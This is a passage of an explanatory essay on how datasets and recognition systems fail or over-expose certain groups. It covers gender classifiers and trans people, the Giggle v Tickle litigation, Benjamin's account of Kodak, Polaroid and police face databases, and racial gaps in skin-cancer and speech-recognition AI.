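Among the groups that had a correct label, the services mislabelled trans men most often. On average, they mislabelled 29.5% of trans men, compared with 2.4% of people who posted under #man, and 12.7% of trans women, compared with 1.7% of people who posted under #woman.

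The researchers inferred the zeros in the last row from the list of labels rather than measuring them. As in the 1,000-person test, overall accuracy depends on whether testers include people whose gender has no label. The average is 88.4% over the four groups with a correct label and 50.5% over all seven. Neither figure is an estimate for the general public, because the sample has a far higher share of trans and nonbinary people than most crowds do.

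The researchers warn against reading the top two rows as results for cisgender people, whose gender matches the sex they were assigned at birth, because trans men and women also use #man and #woman. People who post under #transman have chosen to announce that they are trans, and may look different on average from trans men who don't. Each photograph also showed one clear, unfiltered face with at least three-quarters of it visible, so error rates on ordinary pictures are probably higher.

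The researchers thought the companies' training data probably lacked trans people, or at least those who don't look the way people expect men and women to look. They had no access to that data, so this remains a guess, as was the similar explanation for darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*.

They also compared the results with the captions people had written for their photographs. All the services labelled one genderqueer person as female, although the caption asked readers not to use "she" or "her". Three services labelled an agender person (someone with no gender) in a "not cis" T-shirt as male, and Amazon labelled them as female. Some trans people might welcome the labels. The researchers mention a trans woman who wrote that she was having a hard day because of distress about her gender, and whom the services labelled as a "lady" and a "girl". The researchers could only imagine her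 reaction, because the people in the photographs never saw the labels.

Scheuerman and colleagues destroyed the images after the study to protect the people in them, so nobody can run the same test on newer products. The results describe the services only as they were in 2019.

### Where the labels come from

In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (2020), Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues studied the databases that developers use to train and test such software. They searched computing papers from 2014 to 2019 for the names of face databases and read the documentation of 92 image databases. Of these, 33 label each picture by gender, race or both. Another 25 give only totals for the whole collection, such as "56% female", and 34 give no information on gender or race.

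| | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Databases with a label on each picture | 33 | 15 |
| Makers describe how they assigned the labels | 4 | 6 |
| Makers also give a source for their categories | 2 | 3 |

The makers of the other 29 databases with gender labels may have had a careful method and not written it down. Either way, anyone who trains software on these databases can't tell whether the labels came from the people pictured, from a film website or from a stranger looking at the pictures.

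Dataset makers hardly agreed on racial categories. The Radboud Faces Database has two, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". PubFig, a set of public figures, has "White", "Asian", "Black" and "Indian". The documentation of MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of celebrities, uses the obsolete terms "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" and describes its three categories as covering all the major races. In MORPH, whose photographs come from public records, 33 people had different races recorded on different pictures. Its makers settled some cases by taking the race that appeared on at least half of a person's pictures, and others by looking at the pictures and agreeing among themselves. They put the remaining people under "other".

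Nearly every database has two gender categories, with only minor oddities. PubFig labels people as "male" or "attractive woman", with no plain "female". RAF-DB, a set of facial expressions, labels 5% of its faces "unsure".

Buolamwini's Pilot Parliaments Benchmark is one of the two databases that give both a method and a source for their gender labels. It takes its two gender categories from the products she was testing. Careful documentation lets a reader see that a category is missing, but people in that category still have no label.

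### What trans people said about the software

For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism*, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 trans people by phone, including three who worked in technology. They asked about possible uses of gender recognition software in marketing, security and robots, and chose examples that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The participants' attitudes were overwhelmingly negative. They doubted that software could detect something as subjective as gender, and they worried about privacy and being misgendered.

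Their worries came from experience with people. Nonbinary participants said strangers never got their gender right. One participant described wearing longer clothes or leaning forward to hide his chest. Several said they had more control over how they appeared online, and one chose camera angles that made his jaw look more masculine. Software that infers gender from profile pictures would return some of that control to strangers.

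The researchers interviewed thirteen people, whom they found mainly through Facebook groups, personal contacts and flyers, so the interviews can help explain why someone might object to AGR but can't show how many trans people do. Most of the questions also concerned imagined situations. The evidence in this area comes from a small group of connected researchers. Scheuerman worked on the interviews, the audit and the database study, and Keyes thanks Scheuerman in their acknowledgements.

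### Giggle v Tickle

A dispute over a selfie went through the Australian courts between 2022 and 2026. Sall Grover founded Giggle, a social app she designed as a safe space for women. New users had to upload a selfie, and software from Kairos, one of the companies in Buolamwini's follow-up audit, checked whether the face was a woman's. Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman whose Queensland birth certificate records her as female, registered in about February 2021 and passed the check.

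In September or early October that year, Tickle found that she could no longer post or comment. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), someone at the company, probably Grover, had looked at the selfie and decided to exclude her. Tickle emailed, phoned and texted Grover, but did not get her access back. According to a chronology in the court's files, the company's view that no trans women should have access dates from around June 2020. Grover believes that only sex at birth can make someone a man or a woman.

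| Date | Court | Decision | Damages (Australian dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Federal Court, one judge | Indirect discrimination | $10,000 |
| May 2026 | Full Federal Court, three judges | Two acts of direct discrimination | $20,000 |
| September 2026 | High Court | Refused to hear Grover's appeal | Unchanged |

Indirect discrimination means imposing a condition that isn't openly discriminatory but disadvantages a protected group. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2024), Justice Robert Bromwich held that the app required users to look like cisgender women in their photographs, which disadvantaged trans women. He rejected the claim of direct discrimination because the evidence didn't establish that Grover knew Tickle was trans, and found that Grover had thought Tickle looked like a man. According to LSJ's *Tickle v Giggle*, this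 was the first time a court had tested these provisions since Parliament amended the Sex Discrimination Act in 2013.

The appeal judges disagreed that Grover had to know Tickle was trans. The Act defines gender identity to include a person's gender-related appearance, so they held that excluding Tickle because of how she looked in a selfie was direct discrimination, and that refusing to let her back in was a further act of it. Grover's side had also argued that the app was a special measure to promote equality between men and women, which the Act allows, but the judges held that such a measure is no defence to a claim of gender identity discrimination.

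The judges stressed that they were interpreting the Act, not judging whether it was a good law. They also noted that nobody had argued for any of the general exemptions, one of which covers services that by their nature can only be provided to one sex. The ruling therefore doesn't settle every dispute about women-only services. Critics included the blog Law and Religion Australia, whose post *Giggle v Tickle, the Federal Court Appeal* (2026) calls the ruling "Two Steps Back" in its subtitle. Watson (2026), in *High Court rejects Sall Grover appeal in long-running gender case*, reports that some legal observers had expected the High Court to take the case. The High Court declined on 10 September, finding "no reason to doubt" the lower court's reading of the special measures rule, which ended the litigation.

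The software gave Tickle the label she would have given herself, and a person overruled it, so her exclusion was not a case of biased software. Keyes had imagined the opposite sequence, in which software raises an alarm and a human operator responds. The case is good evidence that judging gender by looks can shut a trans woman out of a service, but not that software does this more often than people do. Neither method took Tickle's own account into account.

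The appeal judges did not require a company to know that a person is trans, so their reasoning might also apply to a company whose software rejects trans women. They didn't have to decide that question, because the software in this case had admitted Tickle.

### Objections and replies

The four services in the 2019 audit labelled 70.5% of the trans men as male. Software that detected sex at birth would have labelled nearly all of them as female. The result doesn't fit some critics' claim that the software recognises sex, not identity, and so can't be wrong about anyone's gender. The College Fix's *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex, not gender identity* takes this view of the audit.

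The objection is stronger in its milder form, that the software only predicts how a face looks to other people. This fits the results, and Clarifai makes roughly this claim with its term "gender appearance". Such predictions are also useful for some purposes, such as counting how often films show people whom viewers would take for women.

But many users want to know people's genders, not just how they look. The 12 research teams in Keyes's sample used the software for this purpose. Companies do too, according to Scheuerman. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), Scheuerman said that retailers want to know a shopper's gender to sell them suitable products, and mentioned a Canadian mall that had hidden a camera in a kiosk for this purpose. Even for recording appearance, two labels are too few, because viewers are sometimes unsure whether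 a person looks male or female.

Others argue that every system makes mistakes and that trans people are a small part of the population. Hamidi and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.4 million trans people in the US, about 0.6% of adults (their paper has 0.06%, apparently a misplaced decimal point). If a third of these people are nonbinary, the rest are half men and half women, and the audit's error rates apply, the software's overall error rate would be about 2.3%, compared with 2.05% if there were no trans people. A shop that only wants to know roughly how many women visit could reasonably ignore the difference.

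When a gender classifier controls a door, each error stops a person. At the audit's rates, a classifier at a women's changing room would turn away about 17 of every 1,000 women who resemble the #woman group and 127 of every 1,000 trans women. Most of the people it wrongly stopped would not be trans, because there are so many more women who aren't, so they would have a reason to object too.

Keyes gives two replies to the argument from small numbers. The first is that errors that fall mostly on one group are discrimination. This seems too quick, since nearly every system has uneven error rates, and it matters what happens to people as a result. The second, more persuasive reply is that trans people already meet forms, buildings and medical systems that treat them as exceptions, so an error that looks rare to the developer adds to many others for the person who receives it. The software is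 also likely to make the same mistake about the same face each time.

A fair objection is that reading papers can show what researchers assumed but not whether anyone was harmed as a result. Keyes's account of violence is a prediction about bathroom systems that were mostly still proposals, and neither the later audit nor the interviews recorded an assault or arrest resulting from a gender classifier's mistake. The audit did establish that commercial services make far more mistakes about trans people, and the interviews show why those mistakes could hurt. But the claim that a wrong label could lead to serious injury still rests on how people have treated trans people when no such software was involved.

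Erasure doesn't depend on that step, because readers can see which genders a study counted. The 12 teams had published conclusions about men and women on social networks, and any trans users in their data had either been given a label they hadn't chosen or been left out.

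## Why does Benjamin say that being seen can also be a harm?

Sometimes people would be better off missing from a dataset. In *The New Jim Code*, the introduction to *Race After Technology*, Benjamin (2019) describes an audit of California's gang database. Black and Latino people made up 87% of the entries, and many entries were for babies under one, some of them listed as "self-described gang members". Federal rules require records to be removed after five years, but some were due to stay for more than 100. People in the database face more surveillance and lose some of their rights, whether or not they know they are in it.

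Scholars use "hypervisibility" to mean being watched, recorded or singled out more than others. Benjamin argues that this often happens to the same people whom other technology fails to recognize.

### The New Jim Code

Benjamin defines the New Jim Code as new technologies that reproduce existing inequities but people promote and see as more objective or progressive than the discrimination of an earlier era. She adapted the name from Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow*, which argues that the US prison system created a new racial caste by labelling people as criminals under an ideology of colourblindness.

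Benjamin's definition of the New Jim Code covers technology that reproduces an inequity while seeming fairer than what it replaced. An openly racist sheriff also reproduces inequity, but doesn't seem fair. The appearance of fairness matters to Benjamin because people find it harder to challenge a biased decision when it comes from something that looks scientific.

Benjamin does not treat intent as a condition for harm. Some of the designs she has in mind explicitly strengthen a hierarchy, many repeat social divisions by ignoring them, and some are meant to fix racial bias but make it worse. In a favourable review, Hopkins lists the four dimensions of the New Jim Code around which Benjamin organises the book: engineered inequity, default discrimination, coded exposure and technological benevolence.

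### Five senses of exposure

In *Coded Exposure*, the book's third chapter, Benjamin (2019) starts from five dictionary definitions of "exposure". She moves between them freely and doesn't match each one to a case, so the pairing below is only a guide.

| Sense of "exposure" | A case from the chapter |
|---|---|
| The amount of light that reaches a surface | Colour film that recorded dark skin without detail |
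| Disclosing a secret | Britain's 2009 pilot project to check asylum seekers' origins from their DNA, hair and nails |
| Being unprotected | Police "hot lists" of faces, disproportionately Black, that software compares with people in public |
| Being at risk of financial loss | The idea that Whiteness works like property, whose value images can protect |
| Being presented to view | Saartjie Baartman, a South African woman whom Europeans put on show in London and Paris from 1810 |

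Coded exposure covers both failing to see people and putting them at risk by seeing them. The British project exposed people to this second harm, and its method was flawed. It mainly targeted East Africans, because Somalis fleeing persecution could get asylum and officials suspected that some applicants who claimed to be Somali were really Kenyan. Geneticists objected that DNA doesn't follow national borders. Giving a sample was officially voluntary, but caseworkers could hold a refusal against the applicant.

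### Kodak's Shirley cards

In the mid-1950s Kodak sold almost all the colour film in the US and also printed customers' pictures. After the government acted against this monopoly in 1954, Kodak designed a small printer for independent labs. Kodak sent each lab unexposed negatives and a finished print of a studio model, Shirley Page, and the lab adjusted its machine until its own print matched. Ray DeMoulin, who ran the division, gives this account in GBH's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin-Tone Standard* (2014). Later models were also called "Shirley". In the early days they were all white, and the cards often carried the word "normal".

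A worker at a Hollywood lab told the broadcaster that "if Shirley looked good, everything else was OK", so the card was in effect a benchmark with one person in it.

The film caused a separate problem. Film can record detail only within a certain range of brightness, known as its dynamic range. Suppose the brightest thing a film can record is ten times as bright as the darkest. One child's face has brightnesses from 10 to 40, and a darker child's face has brightnesses from 2 to 8. Either face fits within the film's range on its own, but together they run from 2 to 40, a range of 20 to 1. If the photographer sets the camera to record from 4 to 40, the darker child's face loses detail below 4, and if the photographer sets it to record from 2 to 20, the lighter child's face washes out.

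Benjamin attributes the underexposure of dark skin to the Shirley cards, because they made a white model's skin the norm. This conflates printing with what the film records. Labs used the cards when printing, and a print can't restore detail that the film never recorded. *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm* (Roth, 2009), Benjamin's main source for this history, traces the bias to the film's chemistry and the design of digital cameras. Lorna Roth, a media scholar in Canada, interviewed technical staff at Kodak and television networks, and retold the history in ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016).

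| | Benjamin | Roth's 2016 essay |
|---|---|---|
| First cards | 1950s | 1940s |
| Complaints about school photographs | Desegregation put Black and white children in one frame, and Black parents objected | Parents complained in the 1950s about pictures Kodak took in Rochester, New York |
| What led Kodak to act | Makers of chocolate and wooden furniture complained, and Kodak faced competition in Asia | The same, with the business complaints in the mid-1960s and 1970s |
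| What Kodak changed | The cards, following its Japanese rival Fuji | The film from the early 1980s, and the cards in 1996 and 1997 |

In both accounts, parents complained first, Kodak discussed their complaints, and it changed the film only after two large business customers said that their advertisements didn't show the difference between milk and dark chocolate, or between one wood and another. Benjamin connects the parents' complaints to desegregation, which Roth's essay doesn't mention. Ramirez (2020), in *How 20th Century Camera Film Captured a Snapshot of American Bias*, makes the connection more strongly than Benjamin does, linking the complaints to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools.

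Some retellings also present one of Roth's guesses as fact. Kodak advertised an improved film as able to photograph "the details of a dark horse in low light". ZUM reports Roth's suspicion that this was code for dark skin. Ramirez omits the uncertainty, as does Smith (2013) in *'Racism' of early colour photography explored in art exhibition*.

Most of this history depends on what Kodak's staff remembered decades later. Benjamin and Ramirez both draw on Roth's interviews, so their agreement adds little independent support. The staff also disagree. Jim Lyon, who joined Kodak in the 1970s, told GBH that he began using many Black models in tests because it seemed right, and that the practice caught on quickly. According to 99% Invisible's *Shirley Cards*, Earl Kage, who managed Kodak's research studios, said the company had never considered that a wider range would improve pictures of dark skin.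 If both are right, Kodak's reasons varied between departments or over time. Business pressure is still the best-supported explanation for the timing of the new film.

### Polaroid and the passbooks

Under apartheid, Black South Africans over 16 had to carry a passbook with their photograph, fingerprints and employer's name. Police could jail anyone without one. Thompson, in *The Labour of Solidarity*, cites a 1971 newspaper report that about 44,000 people, half of South Africa's prisoners, were in jail for breaking the pass laws.

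In 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist at Polaroid, and her colleague Ken Williams learned that South Africa was using the company's products for passbooks. They founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement, which demanded that Polaroid stop all sales to the country. Polaroid fired them both. The company left South Africa in 1977, after evidence emerged that its distributor had been selling to the government.

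Benjamin writes that the South African government used Polaroid's ID-2 camera, which had a "boost button" for extra flash, to take clearer passbook pictures of Black people. She sees this as the reverse of the Kodak case, in which a Black child needed a better photograph, because a better passbook photograph helped the police control the person in it.

The evidence for that detail is weak. Jelonnek (2019), in *Polaroid in Südafrika*, reports that Polaroid employees said 65 ID-2 systems were sold to South Africa, 52 to private companies and 13 to the army. They denied that the ID-2 was used for passbooks, but said that about 10% of passbook photographs were taken on Polaroid film with other cameras. Jelonnek doubts parts of this statement. He also looked for a passbook in the ID-2's format and couldn't find one, so he considers it certain only that the machines were sold there.

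The claim that Polaroid designed the button for South Africa is weaker still. Benjamin doesn't make it, but she discusses two artists who do, Adam Broomberg and Oliver Chanarin. In Smith's article, Broomberg says that black skin absorbs 42% more light and that the button boosts the flash by exactly 42%, which "makes me believe it was designed for this purpose". Polaroidland's *Polaroid and Apartheid* (2013), a post by a historian of the company, answers that Polaroid built the system mainly for Americans, most of them white, and added the button for anyone with darker skin. Jelonnek's list of ID-2 customers supports this, since it includes hundreds of US colleges and several states' driving licence offices. The post also points out that black skin has many tones, so no single percentage could be right.

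The passbook harmed people because police could stop them and demand it. A blurry photograph would not have changed the law, so Benjamin's broader argument does not depend on the button. But the uncertainty about the button does matter to her narrower claim that a feature designed to photograph dark skin more clearly served apartheid.

### HP's webcam

In 2009 Hewlett-Packard sold a MediaSmart computer whose webcam turned to follow the user's face. In a video from that December, the camera follows a white person but stops when a Black man enters the picture. He jokes that his Blackness is interfering with the computer's ability to follow him. HP said the software had difficulty recognising features in low light.

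Benjamin uses this case to argue that new tools can repeat old failures, so we shouldn't equate innovation with social progress. She compares it with an episode of the sitcom *Better Off Ted* from earlier that year, in which a company installs sensors that can't detect Black employees, who then can't open doors or use the lifts. Managers say this is the opposite of racist, because the system isn't targeting Black people, only ignoring them. They hire white workers to follow Black employees around so that the sensors work.

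Like the white mask episode, the video can't show how often such failures happened. HP's explanation could be true, but dim rooms are a normal place to use a webcam, and HP could have tested for them. ZUM lists a 2010 Nikon camera that kept asking Asian users whether someone had blinked, and Roth blames both failures on developers who hadn't imagined who their customers would be. As evidence that companies could do better, Benjamin cites Tecno, a Chinese phone maker that advertised a phone in sub-Saharan Africa for how well it photographed Black people in low light.

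### Unseen by the software, watched by the police

The stakes are higher in police work. Benjamin cites researchers at Georgetown Law School who obtained more than 10,000 pages of records from over 100 US police departments and found that African Americans are overrepresented in the face databases police use. The researchers also cited several studies in which the software was especially bad at recognising Black faces. Suspects are therefore "seen too much via surveillance practices and not enough via software".

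The two problems multiply. For a group of people, compared with everyone else,

relative risk of a false match = relative presence in the gallery × relative error rate.

Suppose that 20% of a city's residents are Black, but 50% of the faces in the police gallery are. A Black resident is then four times as likely as another resident to be in the gallery (50/20 against 50/80). If the software is also twice as likely to wrongly match a stranger to a Black face in the gallery as to another face, a Black resident's risk of a false match is eight times another resident's. Even if better software removed the difference in accuracy, the risk would still be four times as high. This is a simplification, since false matches also depend on whom the police are searching for, as the National Physical Laboratory noted in its British test.

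The calculation supports Benjamin's view that accuracy alone doesn't remove the inequality, but accuracy still matters. If the software almost never matched strangers, eight times a tiny risk would still be tiny, and the main remaining inequality would be in who gets correctly identified.

"Recognising Black faces poorly" can mean missed matches or false ones. A missed match could spare someone an arrest. Only a false match fits both halves of Benjamin's claim, because the person has to be in the gallery and the software has to wrongly match someone else's face to theirs.

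For this reason she doubts that more inclusive data is enough. She points to a contract under which a Chinese company would collect Zimbabweans' faces to improve its recognition of different ethnic groups.

### Fanon, Foucault and Browne

In *Black Skin, White Masks*, the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon describes a white child on a Paris street who points at him and tells his mother that he is frightened. Fanon tries to laugh it off but can't. Benjamin draws from this the idea that someone can be looked at without being truly seen. The child notices Fanon's race and mistakes him for a threat. Similarly, a camera can detect a Black face while a police officer misjudges the person.

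The philosopher Michel Foucault wrote that "visibility is a trap". In his account of surveillance, people who know they might be watched discipline themselves, and the watchers collect information about them without talking to them. Benjamin adds that surveillance doesn't affect everyone equally. Most people now carry a device that records them, but police stops and reports from suspicious neighbours fall more heavily on Black people. She draws on the surveillance scholar Simone Browne, who has traced the long history of watching Black people, to argue that policing people before they have committed a crime fits that history, though critics call it a break with American principles.

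Jelonnek considers whether the passbooks made South Africa into the kind of all-seeing system Foucault described, and concludes that this credits the government with more competence than it had. People forged and altered their passbooks, and reported so many as lost that the office in charge couldn't cope. The system was still brutal to those it caught.

### Choosing when to be seen

If being unseen and being seen can both be harmful, it matters who decides whether a person is seen. Benjamin borrows the phrase "strategic invisibility" from the literary scholar Britt Rusert, who uses it with "calculated visibility" to describe how African Americans have chosen when to appear and when to hide. Benjamin concludes that privacy for oppressed people is partly about what they choose to expose.

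Benjamin gives one example of a choice to expose a body and another of a refusal to do so. In 1955 Mamie Till-Mobley let the public see the mutilated body of her murdered son, Emmett Till, because she thought everyone needed to know what had happened. In 2002 a South African committee brought home what France said were Saartjie Baartman's remains, which a museum had displayed until 1974. There was doubt about whether they were hers, but the committee refused DNA tests because it thought that examining her again would repeat the original violation.

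For datasets, this means a group's absence isn't always a harm. People may have chosen to stay out, and an auditor who counts faces can't tell that from neglect. But staying out can also harm people. India's Aadhaar programme gives residents a 12-digit number tied to their biometric data. Enrolment is legally voluntary, yet people need the number for hundreds of welfare programmes, and Benjamin cites reports of children who went without school lunches because the system couldn't authenticate them. Those children were already enrolled, so they were invisible within a system meant to cover everyone.

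### What old cases can establish

People could disagree about whether anyone was to blame in the Kodak story. Dark skin reflects less light, so it's harder to photograph in a dim room with any camera. According to Polaroidland, executives' ignorance about race didn't alter how light reacts with silver halide, the light-sensitive material in film. Benjamin regards the film's failure as a choice, and quotes a photographer who says so.

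Kodak's later film is the best evidence that the limits of its old film were not simply limits of physics, because the company's chemists managed to widen the range of browns once it had a reason to. A charge of erasure also requires an available alternative, and the better film was one, though the case doesn't show exactly how early Kodak could have made it.

The inference from film to present datasets is weaker. Benjamin chose cases that fit her argument, and such cases can show that a pattern is possible but not how common it is. Film chemistry also has no direct effect on a model trained on digital images. Any shared cause would have to be in how companies work, such as testing products on people who resemble their existing customers. This is plausible, and Roth found it at Kodak, but researchers have to check for it in each dataset, as Buolamwini did by counting faces.

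Benjamin and Roth differ on motive too. Roth writes that the designers had "a low level of awareness", and that technologies can't be racist in themselves. Benjamin says that camera defaults aren't simply a harmless result of designers' unexamined biases. Neither alleges a plot, so they disagree mostly about how much blame a company deserves for not checking for bias.

### Are glitches evidence?

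Benjamin argues elsewhere in the book that people dismiss racist glitches as passing errors when they should treat them as signals of lasting discrimination in design. One of her examples is a 2013 tweet by a Black woman whom Google Maps had told to turn right on "Malcolm Ten Boulevard". The woman wrote that she then knew no Black engineers worked at Google. *Discriminatory data*, a review in *Radical Philosophy*, retells the example and accepts that the error could be random, but argues that a Black engineer would have noticed and corrected it.

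A single glitch is weak evidence about whether designers neglected a group. It should change our minds only if it is much more likely when they did than when they didn't. Software that reads "X" as a Roman numeral would be right about Pope Pius X, and a careful team could easily miss names in which X isn't a numeral. The evidence is weaker still because people share the glitches that look racist and forget the rest. A program that misread one name in 100 from every group would still produce plenty of embarrassing examples with Black names.

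Error rates for each group solve this problem because they include the cases where nothing went wrong. A company's response to complaints is also informative. The flaw in Kodak's film could have been an oversight, but Kodak acted on a chocolate maker's complaints and not on parents'. That response is better evidence of a structural cause than the flaw itself.

Reviewers have raised few objections. *Discriminatory data* is mostly admiring, but finds it "not always clear how far technology can or does codify beauty", a theme Benjamin develops through an essay by the disability activist Mia Mingus. A harder objection is that nothing could disprove her argument, because software that misses Black people makes them invisible and software that detects them exposes them. Her argument avoids this problem if we judge each use by whether people can refuse it and what others do with the result. By that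 test, using someone's face to unlock their own phone is harmless, but keeping it in a police gallery may not be.

Benjamin's recent remarks about AI focused more on institutions than on images. In Singapore in November 2026, she gave the example of Britain's A-level algorithm, which used schools' past results. The harm therefore came from information the system had about students' schools, not from cameras or a group missing from the data.

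## Are people missing from medical, speech and survey data in the same way?

Many people don't want software to guess their gender or compare their face with a police gallery. But patients usually want a correct diagnosis, and people who dictate messages want the software to understand them, so being missing from the data can mean losing a useful service.

Medical, speech and survey data can leave people out in the same ways as face data. They can include few or no members of a group, have no label or answer option for them, or lack the records a tester would need to work out how well a system serves them.

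### Skin disease

In *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 21 freely available datasets that developers use to train and test software for diagnosing skin cancer. Of the 106,950 images in these datasets, about three-quarters came with the patient's age and sex, but only 2.1% came with a skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, the six-step scale that Buolamwini used. Of the 2,436 images with some information on skin type, ten showed type V skin and one showed type VI, the darkest.

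Less than 0.5% of the images with a recorded skin type show dark skin, and the share among the other 104,000 or so images is unknown. The datasets therefore have too few images known to show dark skin, and most of their images have no recorded skin type, so even a developer who wanted to report errors by skin type could not have done so with those images.

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, built a test set to fill the gap. They collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, all diagnosed by biopsy, including 208 of light skin (types I and II) and 207 of dark skin (types V and VI). They matched these two groups by diagnosis, age, sex and the date of the photograph, so that differences in accuracy would be less likely to come from other differences between the patients.

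They tested three programs that separate malignant lesions from benign ones. Each score below is the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen malignant lesion as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1.

| Program | Earlier test | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, after retraining | Dark skin, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
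| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | not retrained | not retrained |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

All three programs did worse on dark skin, where DeepDerm did no better than guessing. ModelDerm caught about 20 of 49 cancers on light skin but only about 6 of 48 on dark skin. DeepDerm caught about 34 of the 49 on light skin and about 11 of the 48 on dark skin.

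Dark skin doesn't explain most of the fall from the earlier scores, since the programs also did far worse on light skin than in their original tests. The Stanford set includes rare diseases, and it contains only lesions that a doctor was unsure enough about to biopsy. When the researchers kept only common diseases, all three programs improved but remained below their earlier scores. ModelDerm, whose training images came from both white and Asian patients, then had no gap between light and dark skin, while the other two programs, trained mostly on white patients, still had one.

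Retraining on the Stanford images closed the gap for both programs that the researchers could retrain. A training method designed to be fairer, applied to DeepDerm without the new images, did not close it. This is good evidence that missing images caused much of the gap, and a better result than researchers usually got from balancing face datasets. But the retraining and test images came from the same collection, so the programs might do less well at another hospital.

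Adding photographs helps less if their labels are wrong. Three dermatologists who looked at the Stanford photographs without seeing the biopsy results together identified 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. For common diseases, the figures were 93% and 62%. Developers often treat such judgements as the correct labels, so a program trained on them could learn to miss the same cancers. A test set labelled in the same way would count those misses as correct.

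*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a December 2025 review of 18 studies, again found that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin. But the mix of diseases in the training data may be a bigger problem than skin tone. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026), Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues point out that the main training collections consist mostly of cancers and similar growths, while clinics in poorer countries see many patients with eczema, scabies and fungal infections.

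They trained a model on two large cancer collections and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each category. It scored 0.62 on the eight kinds of growth it had learned and 0.21 on seven broad categories made up mostly of other conditions, where guessing would score about 0.14. On the Stanford images, this model did worst on the lightest skin, with a gap of 0.14 between its best and worst results by skin tone. Across the four models they tested, the gap ranged from 0.10 to 0.18.

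Kunwor and colleagues conclude that the mix of diseases matters more than skin tone. The large drop in performance on unfamiliar diseases supports this, but their evidence on skin tone is weak. Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, and the difference between the best and worst of three groups will be above zero by chance alone. The two tests also used different tasks, one with two answers and the other with seven. Their result is still a useful warning to anyone who audits a dataset by counting skin tones, because a dataset with balanced skin tones could have no pictures of scabies.

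They also found that a little extra data can help a lot. Given only ten labelled examples of each unfamiliar category, a model already trained on a wide range of skin conditions scored 0.41 on those categories, while the cancer model scored 0.19.

### Speech recognition

Researchers score speech recognition by comparing the software's transcript with one made by a person:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words spoken.

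If someone says "he a pastor" and the software writes "he's a pastor", one word in three is wrong, so the error rate is 33%. Leaving out "is" this way is a regular feature of African American English, a dialect with its own consistent rules of grammar and pronunciation.

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 clips from each group, matched by clip length and the speaker's age and gender. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems made more errors for Black speakers. These averages understate the practical difference. A transcript with half its words wrong is close to useless, and 23% of Black speakers' clips had error rates at least that high, compared with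 1.6% of white speakers' clips.

The researchers then looked for the part of the software that caused the gap. The systems' vocabularies covered 98% to 99% of the words each group used, so missing words could not explain it. The researchers also compared recordings of 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", each spoken by both a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age. The average error rate across the five systems was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Because the words were identical, the difference had to come from the sound of the recordings.

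Koenecke and colleagues wrote that the "likely cause" of speech recognition systems' higher error rates for Black speakers was too little training audio from Black speakers. They inferred this without access to the companies' training data, and the usual explanation for the errors reported in *Gender Shades* is a similar inference. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a study of how people experience speech recognition failures, treats the lack of audio from Black speakers as an established cause.

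Race alone was also a rough guide to who got a bad transcript. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, had a median error rate of 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento, California. The median for Black speakers in Princeville, North Carolina, was 38%. The Rochester speakers used far fewer features of African American English than the Princeville speakers. The Princeville interviews were also older and recorded on cassette, which may have added to the errors. All the white speakers were from California, so some of the overall gap between Black and white speakers could be regional.

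In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) tested five speech recognition systems on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. They looked at two features of the dialect, leaving out "is" or "are" and shortening the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test". Leaving out the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while shortening mostly affected the word itself. Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall, but the effect of these two features did not consistently shrink. More than a third of the utterances came from interviews in the 1960s, so the results may not apply fully to people talking to their phones today.

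Other accents have not reliably caught up either. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent with the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Comparing against the worst accent gives larger gaps than comparing against a typical one would.

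Developers might not notice when a system works badly for some accents, because only 12 of the 61 tests in their own reports on these systems used a benchmark designed to include different accents. A new system can therefore get much worse for some speakers without affecting its published scores. On one test set, a system that Meta built to cover many more languages had an error rate 65 points higher for people with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, than the OpenAI system released before it.

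Adding data has had mixed results in speech. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which training on equal amounts of each dialect still left unequal error rates. But *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) reports that a model retrained only on stuttered speech made the fewest errors on both stuttered and fluent speech, fewer than one retrained on a mixture of the two.

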